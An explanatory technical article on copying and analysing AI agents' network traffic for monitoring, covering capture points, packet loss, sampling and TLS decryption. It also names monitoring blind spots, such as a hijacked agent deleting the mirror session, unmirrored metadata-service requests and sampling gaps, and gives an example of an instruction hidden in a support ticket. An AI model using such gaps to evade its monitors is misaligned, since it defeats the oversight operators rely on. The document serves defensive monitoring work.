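# Traffic Mirroring for Monitoring Deployed AI Agents

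## What traffic mirroring is and what an agent's traffic contains

Traffic mirroring sends a copy of live traffic to a separate analysis system while the original goes on to its destination. Network engineers have used it for decades to look for intrusions and trace faults, and security vendors now offer it as a way to monitor AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model, in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result. Nearly every step of an agent's work therefore travels as a message between programs, often on machines that belong to different companies, and a device or program at the right point can copy it.

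### One run, message by message

Suppose a company has an agent that answers support tickets. A customer writes that the company charged her twice. The agent looks her up in the customer database and e-mails her a reply. The agent runs on the company's own server, the model runs at an outside provider, and the database and the mail system each sit behind a small tool server. After the helpdesk hands over the ticket, ten messages pass between the programs.

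| No. | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Model | Instructions, a list of available tools, the ticket's text |
| 2 | Model | Agent | Tool call: look up the customer |
| 3 | Agent | Database tool | Tool request with the customer's address |
| 4 | Database tool | Agent | Tool result: the customer's record |
| 5 | Agent | Model | All of message 1, plus the first tool call and the record |
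| 6 | Model | Agent | Tool call: send an e-mail, with recipient and body |
| 7 | Agent | Mail tool | Tool request with recipient and body |
| 8 | Mail tool | Agent | Tool result: mail accepted |
| 9 | Agent | Model | All of message 5, plus the second tool call and its result |
| 10 | Model | Agent | A closing message and no further tool call |

The tools also generate traffic. The database tool sends a query to the database and gets rows back, and the mail tool passes the finished e-mail to a mail server. The agent's actions take effect in these exchanges, but usually nothing in them shows that a language model was involved.

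Much larger agents run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model provider an HTTP request consisting mainly of standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, and a list of the conversation and actions so far. The reply arrives as a stream of small events, some containing only a fragment of a word, which the receiving program has to put together. If the reply includes a tool call, Codex runs it, adds the call and its output to the list under a shared identifier, and queries the model again. The loop, which can include hundreds of tool calls, ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call.

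Each request repeats the whole list, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. In the support run, the customer's record is sent three times, in messages 4, 5 and 9. Bolin concedes that the amount of text sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length. If every step adds the same amount, an agent that queries the model 100 times sends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of text to convey 100, so a raw copy of its requests is about fifty times larger than the text would be without repetition. The repetition is also useful, because message 9 contains the model's side of the whole run except the closing message. That is no longer true when an agent condenses old history into a summary, or when it sends a reference to an exchange the provider has stored instead of the text. OpenAI's interface offers such references, but Codex doesn't use them, mainly to keep each request self-contained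 and to serve customers who do not let the provider retain their data.

The agent's own code sits between the model's tool call (message 2) and the request the tool server receives (message 3). That code may block, alter or retry the call, so only the tool traffic shows what reached the tool.

Many tools now share one format for that traffic, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates to 2024, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host (the agent application) that runs one client for each server it uses. A server can be a remote service or a process on the same machine. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of tools with `tools/list` and runs one with `tools/call`, giving its name and arguments, and the reply holds the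 result and an error flag. The rest of the conversation stays with the host, and a server is not supposed to see it, so a copy of MCP traffic shows what the agent requested but rarely why. Servers used to issue a session identifier that the client repeated on every call, but the July 2026 revision removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026). Each request now carries all the information it needs, with the method and the tool's name in its HTTP headers. This makes a single request easier to read, but an observer can no longer use the session identifier to group one client's calls.

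### The definition and where it comes from

A system mirrors an agent's traffic when it receives a copy of the messages themselves and analyses it outside the originals' path, so that each original proceeds without waiting for a verdict. Engineers call such analysis out-of-band, and it can neither hold nor change the original messages. Cane (2026), an engineer who writes about production systems, describes mirrored traffic as "fire-and-forget". Llumnix's *Traffic Mirror* specifies the same behaviour for a gateway, which is a proxy through which an organisation routes its agents' calls to models or tools. The Llumnix gateway does not wait for the mirror, discards its responses, and answers the client as usual if the mirror fails. Only the analysis has to be outside the path. The component that makes the copy may be in it, and Cane notes that copying puts some load on the proxy that does it.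 Because the originals do not wait, the e-mail may already have gone by the time the analysis recognises message 7 as a leak.

Traffic mirroring comes from network security. Ethernet networks once broadcast every packet to every machine, and *Ethernet based Network Security Monitor* (1990) used this to give a single listening machine access to all the traffic on a local network. A staff profile of the monitor's principal architect, L. Todd Heberlein of UC Davis, describes it as the first intrusion detection system that tried to watch a network. Later networks used switches, which send a packet only towards its recipient, so one machine could no longer see all the traffic. Engineers restored that access with port mirroring, where the switch copies the packets on one port to another, and with network taps, devices on the cable that copy whatever passes.

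Scarfone and Mell (2007), in their *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* for the US standards institute NIST, divide network sensors into inline and passive types, a division that now also applies to agent monitoring. Traffic must pass through an inline sensor, much as it passes through a firewall, and the main reason to use one is that it can block attacks. A passive sensor works on a copy of the traffic. It can try to break a suspicious connection by sending reset packets to both ends, but these often arrive too late because the sensor must first see and recognise the attack. Scarfone and Mell recommend inline sensors for organisations that intend to block attacks and passive sensors for the rest. According to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, passive sensors are more common because they add no handling step that would delay packets.

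Cloud networks had no native traffic mirroring until about 2019, when Amazon and Microsoft introduced it (Supasatit, 2019, *How Traffic Mirroring in the Cloud Works*). Akto, a security vendor, now offers Amazon's version as one way to monitor agents that companies build themselves, but this requires the traffic to reach the application unencrypted.

### What mirroring is easily confused with

Inline enforcement is a check in the traffic's path that can block, change or delay a message before it arrives. For example, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts agents' requests to tools and evaluates each against the company's policies before allowing or denying it. That gateway would hold message 7 until the policy engine had evaluated it.

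Self-reported telemetry consists of records that the agent, its framework or its plug-ins produce about themselves. These records can contain more than any copy of the traffic, because code inside the agent has access to data that the agent never sends. The July 2026 revision of MCP specifies the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records, can show a tool call's path from the host through the server to whatever the server contacts next. But every program along the way has to report its own part of the path. A plug-in without the necessary code leaves a gap, and one that an attacker has altered can leave a false entry. A mirrored copy of message 7 does not depend on the sender's record of it. Mirrored traffic can also contain self-reports, however. Message 5 contains the agent's report to the model of what the database returned,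 so someone who mirrors only model traffic gets that report instead of the database's own answer.

Shadow testing is easier to confuse with monitoring because it is also called traffic mirroring. An engineer copies live requests to a new version of some software to test it, while users continue to get answers from the old one. Cane calls this the most common use of mirroring, and Future AGI's *Traffic mirroring*, a vendor's glossary entry, defines the term for language-model gateways as copying a share of production requests to a second model. A tester needs only the requests, since the new version produces its own answers, but someone monitoring an agent also needs the original answers, which contain the tool calls. The Llumnix mirror replicates a sampled share of requests, which suits a test. Workato's *API traffic mirroring* describes mirroring for security, which sends both request and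 response payloads to a security analysis system. Shadow testing can also repeat an agent's actions. If a shadow copy of message 7 reached a second working mail tool, the tool would send the customer a second e-mail. A monitoring system avoids this because it only stores and reads what it receives.

### Three borderline cases

A gateway in observe mode records its verdicts but lets everything through. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* offers this as a `LOG_ONLY` setting, in which the policy engine evaluates each action and logs whether it would have allowed or denied it. Unlike with a mirror, the analysis takes place at the gateway itself. If the gateway holds the request while the engine works, the agent is delayed, and a fault in the engine may cause the agent to fail. On AWS, the same engine can evaluate enforced and log-only policies on one request and act only on the enforced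 ones. Observe mode is best understood as inline enforcement with the enforcement switched off. Its one advantage over a mirror is that it shows what this particular engine would have blocked, under the same conditions it would face when enforcing.

Another gateway might forward each message first and then write it to a log that a separate system analyses. This is mirroring, and the gateway is the capture point, the place where the copy is taken, provided that the log holds the messages themselves rather than a summary and that a full disk or slow log server doesn't hold up the traffic. A change of settings can move a product between mirroring and inline checking. For example, CrowdStrike supplies an MCP proxy that intercepts tool requests and responses and sends them off "for logging and optional processing". Its documentation also gives an example in which policies protect sensitive content.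 If a proxy waits for those policies before passing a result along, it is an inline check.

An audit log that a company fetches from an agent platform every hour is not traffic mirroring, because it is not a copy of the traffic. The platform's developers have chosen which events to record and which fields to fill in, so an entry may record that the agent called the mail tool at 14:03 without including the body of the email. Where the platform also runs the agent, the log is self-reported telemetry. The log resembles mirroring in that the agent does not wait for the fetch and the analysis happens elsewhere. The delay does not disqualify it, since a mirrored copy can be stored for a week before anyone analyses it. If a provider only carried the messages and stored them whole, an hourly download from it would count as mirroring with slow delivery.

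### What people want the copy for

Dashboards need counts. In a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, a company that runs the open-source gateway agentgateway describes how it labels each tool call with a user and a product to see how its internal agents use their tools. The company had also lacked figures on what each user's model calls cost. For MCP traffic, the tool's name in the header is enough for much of this, and the gateway can discard the body. Sampling also does little harm, because counting one message in ten and multiplying by ten is usually accurate enough.

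An audit trail is a record complete and trustworthy enough for someone else to reconstruct and verify what the agent did. Sampled traffic is too incomplete for this. If a mirror keeps each message with a probability of one half, it will capture all ten messages of the support run only about once in a thousand runs. Datadog, a monitoring vendor, advises companies to preserve the path from the initial request through the tool calls to later effects, along with the identities of the people and agents involved. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) doubt that a large deployment can do this for all its agents. If a bank that uses agents to take on new clients logs every model call, reasoning step and tool invocation, they argue, storage and processing become impractical, and the data is also spread across several parties who do not share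 it. They recommend heavy monitoring where the stakes are high and lighter monitoring elsewhere. That seems sensible, although some of the data is the repetition described above, which software can remove. An agent under lighter monitoring may have no audit trail, and the company has to decide which agents will have one before an incident, since it cannot copy traffic that has already passed.

Threat hunting, the search through stored records for signs of an attack that raised no alert, requires the text of the messages. Suppose the customer's ticket had contained a hidden instruction to e-mail her record to an outside address. The counts would look normal, with one lookup and one e-mail. To find the attack, an analyst needs to search the ticket's wording from message 1, the record from message 4, and the recipient and body from message 7 together. A search for one suspicious message can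 easily miss the attack. *AI Security Events* (2025), a draft proposal for a logging standard, warns that agents often spread a single transfer of data over several HTTP exchanges and transform the content on the way. Missing messages are less of a problem for threat hunting than for an audit, because they lower the chance of finding an attack but the analyst can still use the rest.

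## Where the copy is taken and what gets lost

Where a company copies an agent's traffic determines how much of the run it can read. In the support run, a copy taken at the agent's network connection can include all ten messages, while the model provider holds only the six that pass between agent and model. A company can copy packets in its cloud network, copy requests in a proxy, log whole exchanges at a gateway, or collect the copy that a model provider or agent platform has kept. It can also use software on the agent's machine to take a copy, mainly to get around encryption.

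### Copying packets in a cloud network

AWS's *What is Traffic Mirroring?* explains that mirroring packets on Amazon's cloud requires a source, a filter, a target and a session. The source is the network interface of the virtual machine that runs the agent. The filter selects the packets to copy, the target is the machine or load balancer that receives them, and the session links the other three. AWS copies each matching packet at the interface, wraps the copy in another packet using the VXLAN format, and sends it to the target. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot Amazon VPC Traffic Mirroring issues?* tells customers to open UDP port 4789 for these packets. The target removes the wrapper to recover the original packet, including its addresses.

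Google Cloud's *Out-of-band integration overview* describes mirroring rules that are part of the firewall policy and select connections by address, protocol and destination port. Google copies every packet of a matching connection in both directions, wraps it in the Geneve format with an identifier for the network it came from, and sends it to a load balancer that distributes the copies among the collecting machines. Google applies the mirroring rules to outgoing packets before the firewall rules, so the copy includes an agent's attempt to reach an address that the firewall then blocks. Google checks incoming packets against the firewall rules first and does not mirror those it blocks. AWS also does not mirror incoming packets that its network rules drop.

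Neither method needs any change to the agent. AWS points out that nothing running in user space, where ordinary programs run, can disable or tamper with capture at the network interface. An agent that an attacker has taken over therefore can't stop the copy by killing a process on its machine. But it could delete the mirror session if it held credentials for managing the company's AWS account.

The copy is incomplete even when mirroring works as designed. TLS encrypts most of the traffic, so without further measures the packets reveal little beyond addresses, sizes and times. AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists traffic types that the feature cannot mirror, including requests to the instance metadata service, which gives programs on an AWS machine temporary credentials. If a hijacked agent requested those credentials, the mirror would miss the request and record only what the agent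 later did with them over the network. On Google's managed Kubernetes service, an agent and its tool server may run on the same node (a physical or virtual machine), and Google Cloud mirrors the traffic between them only if the operator has turned on intranode visibility.

Other gaps come from configuration, and they are easy to miss because the agent keeps working:

- Google does not mirror a packet if the company has no collector deployment registered in the zone the packet came from.
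- Google's newer mirroring service overrides its older one. If a company mirrored two protocols with the old service and adds a rule for one of them in the new service, it loses the copy of the other.
- AWS mirrors each packet only once, so a second team that sets up its own session for the same agent may receive nothing.
- AWS keeps charging for a session after an engineer has moved the source to a machine type that does not support mirroring, so a bill is no evidence that copies are arriving.

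A company can catch most of these by having the agent's machine send a known request at intervals and checking that the collector receives it.

AWS may also cut packets short, because the wrapper adds 54 bytes to an IPv4 packet. Inside Amazon's network a packet can be as large as 9,001 bytes, and if the target is a single machine with the same limit, AWS truncates the wrapped copy to fit. A full-size packet would then lose its last 54 bytes, which is enough to remove an e-mail address from a tool call. AWS advises customers to lower the source's limit to 8,947 bytes. Traffic to an outside model provider usually travels in packets of at most 1,500 bytes, so it isn't truncated.

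Packet mirroring has some effect on the original traffic, although vendors often claim that mirroring leaves it untouched. On AWS, the copies use the machine's own bandwidth. An interface that receives 1 gigabit per second and sends 1 has to handle 4 once AWS mirrors both directions. When the machine reaches its limit, AWS drops mirrored packets first, which protects the agent but leaves gaps in the record. Google's design affects the agent more. When packets match a mirroring rule, Google Cloud processes both the originals and the copies more slowly. It recommends against mirroring on its third-generation and later machine families because the slower rate cancels out their network speed.

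An agent's traffic is unlikely to come near these limits. A hundred agents that each send a 200,000-byte request every ten seconds produce 16 megabits a second, less than 2% of a gigabit. But if the same machine also moves backups or large files, those transfers can crowd out the copies of the agent's messages.

### What packet loss does to an agent's messages

If the cloud drops a mirrored packet, the collector cannot recover it. Most agent traffic uses TCP, in which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. When only the copy is lost, the real receiver still acknowledges the original, so the sender does not resend it. The collector is not part of the connection and cannot request the packet again. AWS and Google both send the wrapped copy over UDP, which has no acknowledgements, so the lost copy is not resent either.

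The loss leaves a trace in the copy. Slides from SharkFest (2017), a conference for users of the packet analyser Wireshark, recommend looking for the warning "TCP ACKed unseen segment", which means that the copy contains an acknowledgement for data it lacks. Because TCP numbers the bytes it sends, an analyst can also work out how many are missing and where.

Large messages are the most likely to be copied incompletely. A request of 200,000 bytes, about 33,000 words of English, fills 137 packets of 1,460 bytes each. If the mirror loses each packet independently with probability *r*, the whole request arrives with probability (1 − *r*)^137. The only cloud figures at hand for *r* come from a test that one user posted on an AWS forum. The user sent a single stream of data between two machines at increasing speeds. All the original packets arrived, so only mirrored copies were lost. The table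 applies the formula to the user's loss rates.

| Speed of the original stream | Mirrored packets lost | One-packet messages copied whole | 137-packet requests copied whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 Mbit/s | 0.4% | 99.6% | 58% |
| 1,000 Mbit/s | 1.74% | 98% | 9% |
| 1,250 Mbit/s | 6.4% | 94% | about 1 in 8,600 |
| 1,500 Mbit/s | 12.85% | 87% | practically none |

Message 7, the request to send an e-mail, may fit in one packet and would usually survive, but the long model requests, which contain the history of the run, usually would not.

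These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. The user sent packets averaging 450 bytes, and AWS warns that it may drop copies at lower bandwidths when packets are small, so a stream of full-size packets might have done better. The independence assumption is also pessimistic, because mirrors lose packets in bunches when traffic spikes. If the losses at 1.74% came in runs of 50 packets, they would fall on far fewer requests. About 94% of the large requests would arrive whole instead of 9%, though the damaged ones would be missing much more data. However, an agent that sends 200,000 bytes at once creates a small spike itself, so its long requests may be more likely than average to arrive when the buffer is full.

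The effect of a gap in the copy depends on what reads it. A person can still make sense of a request with 1,460 bytes missing, but a program that expects well-formed JSON may reject the entire message. If TLS encrypted the traffic, a missing packet usually makes the rest of its encrypted block unreadable too.

Cloud mirroring descends from port mirroring on physical switches, for which better measurements exist. Zhang and Moore (2007), in *Traffic Trace Artifacts due to Monitoring Via Port Mirroring*, copied the traffic on one link simultaneously with the switch's port mirroring and with a fibre splitter, which diverts part of the light and drops nothing. They then searched the mirrored copy for every packet in the splitter's copy. Mirroring changed the timing and order of packets on both switch models they tried, and they report significant changes, including packet loss, even at very low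 utilisation. In their heavier runs, the two directions of the link together carried 130–140% of what the single mirror port could send, so the port had to drop roughly 23–29% of the traffic. For monitoring agents, loss matters more than reordering or microsecond delays, because TCP's numbering lets software restore the order and an agent's steps are seconds apart. Loss can occur whenever a mirror sends both directions of traffic through one outgoing port.

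*SoftTap* (Sadrhaghighi, Dolati and colleagues, 2021) connects lost traffic to missed attacks. In ordinary port mirroring, each switch copies all its traffic to one port, so a message that crosses three switches is copied three times, and the duplicates leave less capacity for other messages. SoftTap spreads the load across switches by choosing where along its path to copy each flow. In experiments on an emulated network, an intrusion detector fed by SoftTap achieved up to 25% higher recall (the share of attacks it found) than with existing port mirroring. The detector and the attacks were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the copy. However, the 25% figure is a best case from a research prototype, and the detector was looking for network attacks, not agent misbehaviour.

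### Copying requests in a proxy

A proxy that can read the traffic can copy whole requests instead of individual packets, because it receives complete messages. Most proxies already have this feature. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, an operator writes a rule that names a second destination. Gateway API's *HTTP request mirroring*, part of the Kubernetes standard for routing traffic, requires the gateway to send each matching request to both destinations and ignore the second one's reply. Products that implement the standard can choose whether to support mirroring. Envoy Gateway's *HTTPRoute Request Mirroring* documents the same behaviour for Envoy, an open-source proxy.

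Ignoring the second destination's reply is harmless when that destination is a collector, because a collector has nothing useful to send back. But the proxy copies only requests, so replies from the model or the tool return to the agent without being copied. If a proxy mirrored all the traffic of the support run this way, the collector would receive messages 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and none of the even-numbered ones. Later requests would repeat much of what is missing, but the collector would never receive message 10 or the database's own reply in message 4.

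The copied requests may also differ from the originals or fail to arrive. Envoy adds "-shadow" to the host name in the copy, as an example in its *Route mirroring policies* shows, and Google Cloud's load balancer does the same. A collector that sorts messages by destination has to remove the suffix. According to agentgateway's *Mirroring*, the gateway does not retry a copy that fails. Envoy cancels a copy when the request exceeds its buffer limits. An agent's requests grow as its run goes on, so the longest runs are the most likely to be missing from the record. Operators should watch Envoy's counter of these cancellations, although it also includes ordinary retries.

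To get the replies as well, the operator has to add a component that records both sides. Envoy's tap filter does this, though Envoy's *Tap* still labels it experimental. The filter can match exchanges by their headers or by text in the body, and it writes the request and response to a file or streams them to an administrator. By default it keeps only the first 1,024 bytes of each body, about half a percent of a 200,000-byte request. If an agent sends its standing instructions first, those bytes could be nearly the same every time, and the recording would omit the new tool result at the end. The operator can raise the limit, but this uses more memory in a proxy that the agent depends on. For very long bodies and streamed replies, Envoy offers a mode that writes pieces as they arrive, which other software must then join.

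### Does a slow mirror delay the agent?

HelpMeTest's *Traffic Mirroring with NGINX and Envoy for Dark Launch Testing*, a vendor's guide, claims that nginx, a web server and proxy, withholds the real reply until the mirror has answered. If so, a slow collector would delay every step an agent takes. The official nginx documentation, *Module ngx_http_mirror_module*, mentions no such wait. It describes a smaller effect, which is that nginx reads all of a request's body before copying it, even if it has been set to pass the body on as it arrives.

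Roman Arutyunyan, an nginx developer, wrote on the project's mailing list in *mirror delay* (2018) that a mirror usually does not affect the request it copies, but that nginx will not process the next request on the same connection until the mirror has finished. He added that two settings for sending data, `sendfile` and `tcp_nopush`, can together delay the reply itself. In an earlier message, *Performance issue of "ngx_http_mirror_module"* (2017), he wrote that connections carrying only one request stay open until the mirror is done.

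A load test from January 2019 supports Arutyunyan's account over the vendor's. In *nginx mirroring tips and tricks*, Dzyoba used a single client that sent one request after another. nginx handled about 1,000 requests a second without a mirror, with a fast mirror, and with a mirror that returned random errors. When the mirror took one second to answer, the rate fell to about one request a second. In that run, one request came back in 2 milliseconds and the other ten took about a second each. If nginx withheld every reply until the mirror answered, all eleven would have taken about a second. The timings fit a first request that went through at once and ten later ones that each waited for the mirror to answer the previous request.

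Agents tend to send one model request after another over the same open connection, so a slow mirror can delay the next request. There is no delay if the mirror finishes while the model is writing its reply and the tool is running, which often takes several seconds. A collector should therefore accept each copy immediately and analyse it later. If it runs a slow classifier before answering, it could unintentionally delay the agent. HelpMeTest's recommendation to set short timeouts on the mirror is sound, although its explanation is too strong. Google Cloud's load balancer avoids the problem by not waiting for the mirror.

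### Logging whole exchanges at a gateway

A gateway that carries an agent's calls to models or tools handles both the request and the reply, so it can store them together in one log entry. An analyst who works from packets or mirrored requests has to match each reply to its request. The gateway can usually identify the caller too, because it checks credentials before forwarding a call. For the support run, a gateway that carried all the traffic could produce five readable entries, each containing a request and its reply and labelled with the agent's identity.

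To use the gateway, the company has to point each agent at the gateway's address instead of the model provider's, and do the same for each remote tool server. Any agent left out, or any call that goes directly to the provider, is missing from the log. A network rule that blocks direct connections to model providers prevents some of these omissions.

Many gateway logs hold only the time, model, token count and cost of each call, so the operator has to turn on recording of request and response bodies and then check for a size limit like the one in Envoy's tap filter. When a reply is streamed, the gateway should pass each fragment on at once and assemble its own copy separately, because waiting for the complete reply would delay the user.

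If a gateway changes messages, its log should hold both the original and the changed version. A gateway may remove personal data from a prompt, switch to a different model when the first is unavailable, or alter a tool's arguments under a policy. What the agent sent then differs from what the tool received. An investigator needs the version that left the gateway to establish what happened in the outside world, and the version the agent received to understand why it acted as it did.

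### Copies that a provider keeps

A model provider receives every request to the model and writes every reply, so it can hold messages 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 of the support run without the company capturing anything. Some providers and agent platforms offer these records to business customers, either by delivering logs to the customer's storage or by letting the customer's software fetch them through a compliance interface. An administrator turns on the export, and neither the agent nor the network needs to change.

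For some agents, the provider's copy is the only one available. If an employee on a laptop at home uses an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers, none of the agent's model or tool traffic crosses the company's network. The provider's copy can also be more complete, because only the provider has the text that a reference to a stored exchange points to, and only it sees the requests of tools it runs on its own machines, such as web search.

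The export depends on what the provider keeps, so a customer that does not let the provider retain its data can't expect to fetch old conversations later. The provider also decides which fields to include and how soon a record becomes available. If the tools run at the company, the provider can't see messages 3, 4, 7 and 8. A platform that runs the whole agent may well record those tool calls too, but only as self-reported telemetry. A company that wants an independent check can compare the number of exported model calls with the number its own gateway or network recorded.

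### Sampling messages and sampling sessions

Many mirrors copy only a share of the traffic. Gateway API's *GEP-3171*, the proposal that added this option to the Kubernetes standard, lets an operator mirror a percentage or fraction of requests, such as 42% or 5 in 1,000. The sample configuration in agentgateway's documentation copies 50%. These settings sample individual requests, regardless of which run they belong to.

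If reconstructing an attack takes *k* particular messages, and a recorder keeps each message independently with probability *p*, it keeps all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. For the attack hidden in the customer's ticket, *k* was three. A recorder that keeps half of all messages captures all three one time in eight, and one that keeps a tenth captures them one time in a thousand. Later model requests repeat earlier content, which improves these odds somewhat, but tool traffic has no such repetition.

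Sampling whole sessions avoids the multiplication because the recorder decides once per run whether to keep every message or none. At a rate of one tenth, it captures the complete attack one time in ten and stores about as much data as before. If an attacker repeats the same trick in 20 runs, the chance of capturing at least one of them in full is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Message sampling has one advantage when any of the three messages would be suspicious by itself. A recorder that keeps a tenth of messages has a 27% chance of catching at least one of them, compared with 10% for the session sampler. Message sampling can therefore support a simple alarm, such as one for forbidden recipients, but it can't be relied on to reconstruct the run afterwards. Session sampling also becomes less likely to record every step when an attacker spreads the steps over several sessions, because the chances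 of recording each session multiply together.

To sample by session, the recorder needs a value that stays the same throughout a run. Dzyoba shows how to do this in nginx, which can base the decision on any part of a request. Using the API key and a target of 50%, nginx mirrored requests for 11 of 20 keys, and it would make the same decision for a given key every time. An API key is a poor choice for agents because, if each agent has one key for all its runs, some agents are always sampled and others never are. An identifier for each run works better, but MCP no longer issues session identifiers, so the agent's developers or the gateway have to add one to both model and tool requests.

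### Choosing a capture point

For agents that a company runs itself, a gateway log with full bodies is usually the best main record because it has both sides of each exchange in readable form. Packet mirroring complements it well because it shows connections that bypassed the gateway, even when nobody can read their contents, and the agent cannot switch it off from its own machine. For agents that run on a vendor's servers, the company may have only the export.

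| Capture point | What the copy holds | What the company has to change | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet mirroring in a cloud network | Packets in both directions at the agent's network interface, minus excluded types and dropped copies; mostly encrypted | Add a mirror session or mirroring rule and collecting machines; nothing on the agent | The company's cloud administrators, within limits set by the cloud provider |
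| Request mirroring in a proxy | Whole requests without the real replies | Route traffic through a proxy that can read it; add a mirror rule and a collector | The team that runs the proxy |
| Gateway log | Requests and replies with the caller's identity, for traffic that uses the gateway | Point agents and tools at the gateway; turn on body logging and raise size limits | The team or vendor that runs the gateway |
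| Provider or platform export | Retained model requests and replies; tool traffic only where the provider or platform runs the tools or the agent | Agree to retention, turn on the export and collect it | The provider, which sets the fields, delay and retention options; the company's administrator turns it on |

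## How encrypted traffic is made readable

A gateway or a model provider can read an agent's messages because it is one end of the encrypted connection. A packet mirror only copies what passes between the ends, so it collects ciphertext. To read that traffic, a company can decrypt it at its own proxy, give the analysis system each connection's keys, or copy the text on the agent's machine before encryption and after decryption. These methods differ in how much of the agent's setup must change and in who can then read its messages.

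### What a packet mirror shows of a TLS connection

A TLS connection opens with a handshake. The client and server choose encryption methods, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two agree on a secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt the rest of the connection. Mirrored packets still show addresses, sizes and times, and usually the server's name, which the client sends unencrypted in its first message. The certificate was also visible before TLS 1.3, the current version, in which the server encrypts it.

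For the support run, the mirror would show the agent's machine connecting to the model provider and two tool servers. It would also show three requests to the provider, each larger than the last, and a reply to each. It would not show the customer's record or the text of the e-mail. NEOX Networks, which sells packet-capture equipment, concedes in *AI Agents Can Run. But on the Network, They Can’t Hide* that fully inspecting content requires either authorised access to the plaintext or extra data from endpoints and proxies.

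Even the destination of encrypted traffic can fail to identify the service being contacted. An agent often reaches its model through a content-delivery network shared with unrelated services, and network traffic does not show which process opened the connection (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*).

### Why the server's private key is no longer enough

In older versions of TLS, the client could choose a secret, encrypt it with the server's public key and send it to the server. Anyone who held the server's private key could recover the secret from a recording, even years later, and decrypt the whole connection, so companies loaded their own servers' private keys into a passive sensor.

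Modern TLS uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange with fresh numbers for each connection. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The server picks a random *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, and the client picks a random *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each side raises the value it received to its own random number, and both arrive at the same secret, *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. An observer sees both transmitted values but has no practical way to compute the secret from them. The server uses its long-term key only to sign the exchange, which proves who sent it. Once the two sides have deleted *a* and *b*, nobody can recover the secret from a recording, even with the long-term key. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. TLS 1.3 dropped the older method, while TLS 1.2 allows both.

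This changes little for traffic to an outside model provider, because the company never had the provider's private key. It matters for the company's own tool servers, where the sensor can no longer rely on a copy of the server's key. The company could keep those servers on TLS 1.2 with the older method, but then one stolen key would be enough to decrypt every recording ever made of their traffic. It is better to arrange access to the plaintext in advance, because mirrored packets stored without their keys will stay unreadable.

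### Ending TLS at a proxy

A proxy can end the agent's TLS connection, read the request, and open a second TLS connection to the real destination. How much this affects the agent depends on whether it connects to the proxy by name.

A gateway presents a certificate for its own address, and the agent accepts it without further configuration if a public authority issued it. According to Canale and Soulis, most agents, and the software kits for building them, let the user change the model's address with a single environment variable such as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, so the agent's code stays the same.

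With an intercepting proxy, the agent still tries to reach the provider, but the company's network diverts the connection to the proxy. The proxy needs a certificate in the provider's name, which no public authority will issue to the company, so it creates one on the spot and signs it with the company's own certificate authority. The agent accepts this certificate only if that authority is in its trust store, the list of certificate authorities it trusts.

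Adding the authority to the operating system's trust store may not be enough, because many programs use their own. Python's widely used `requests` library, Node.js and Java all do so by default. If a Python agent starts a tool server written for Node.js, an administrator may have to add the authority in two places, and again in every new container image. A missing entry is at least easy to notice, because the connection fails and the agent stops working.

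A client that pins certificates accepts only particular certificates or keys, so it rejects the proxy's substitute even if its trust store includes the authority that signed it. Some tool servers also require a client certificate, and the proxy can't present the agent's certificate because it lacks the matching private key. The company can exempt these connections from interception, but then it captures only ciphertext. If the company controls a tool server that requires client certificates, it can instead issue one to the proxy.

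The company has to trust the proxy with every prompt, tool result and API key that passes through it. With interception, the company also has to protect its certificate authority's private key, because anyone who steals it could impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the authority. The agent also no longer checks the provider's certificate itself, so if the proxy doesn't validate it properly, the company's data could go to an impostor.

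Bernosky (2025) argues in *The AI Black Box* that decrypting proxies are often impractical for high-throughput production systems because they add latency, create a single point of failure and make certificates harder to manage. He wrote it for Qpoint, which sells the host-based alternative, and gives no measurements. His objections about failure and certificates apply to agents, but those about throughput and latency are weaker, because agents produce little traffic and a few extra milliseconds matter little when the model takes seconds to reply. For agents that already use a gateway, terminating TLS there is usually the simplest choice.

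### Exporting session keys

Key export leaves the connection between the agent and the provider intact. The agent's TLS library writes out the secrets of each connection, and the analysis system uses them to decrypt the mirrored packets. Engineers have long debugged encrypted traffic this way in Wireshark. The file is usually in the `SSLKEYLOGFILE` format, named after the environment variable that turns on the export. Each line holds a label for the type of secret, a random number that the client sent unencrypted in the handshake, and the secret itself. The analysis system matches each secret to its connection by finding the same random number in the mirrored packets.

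The agent's code often needs no change, but its TLS library has to support exporting session keys, and someone has to turn the export on. Python's standard TLS settings respond to the SSLKEYLOGFILE environment variable, and Node.js has a command-line option. Other programs ignore the variable, and a vendor's packaged agent may offer no equivalent. Where export works, the agent still checks the provider's real certificate, so certificate pinning and client certificates keep working. A fault in the analysis system also can't interrupt the agent.

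Anyone who has both the keys and the packets can read all the traffic, including any API keys in it. While a connection is still open, someone who has its keys and controls the network path could also alter messages. The company should therefore store keys and packets separately, under different administrators if it can. Separate storage also lets it keep all the traffic encrypted and decrypt only the runs an investigator needs.

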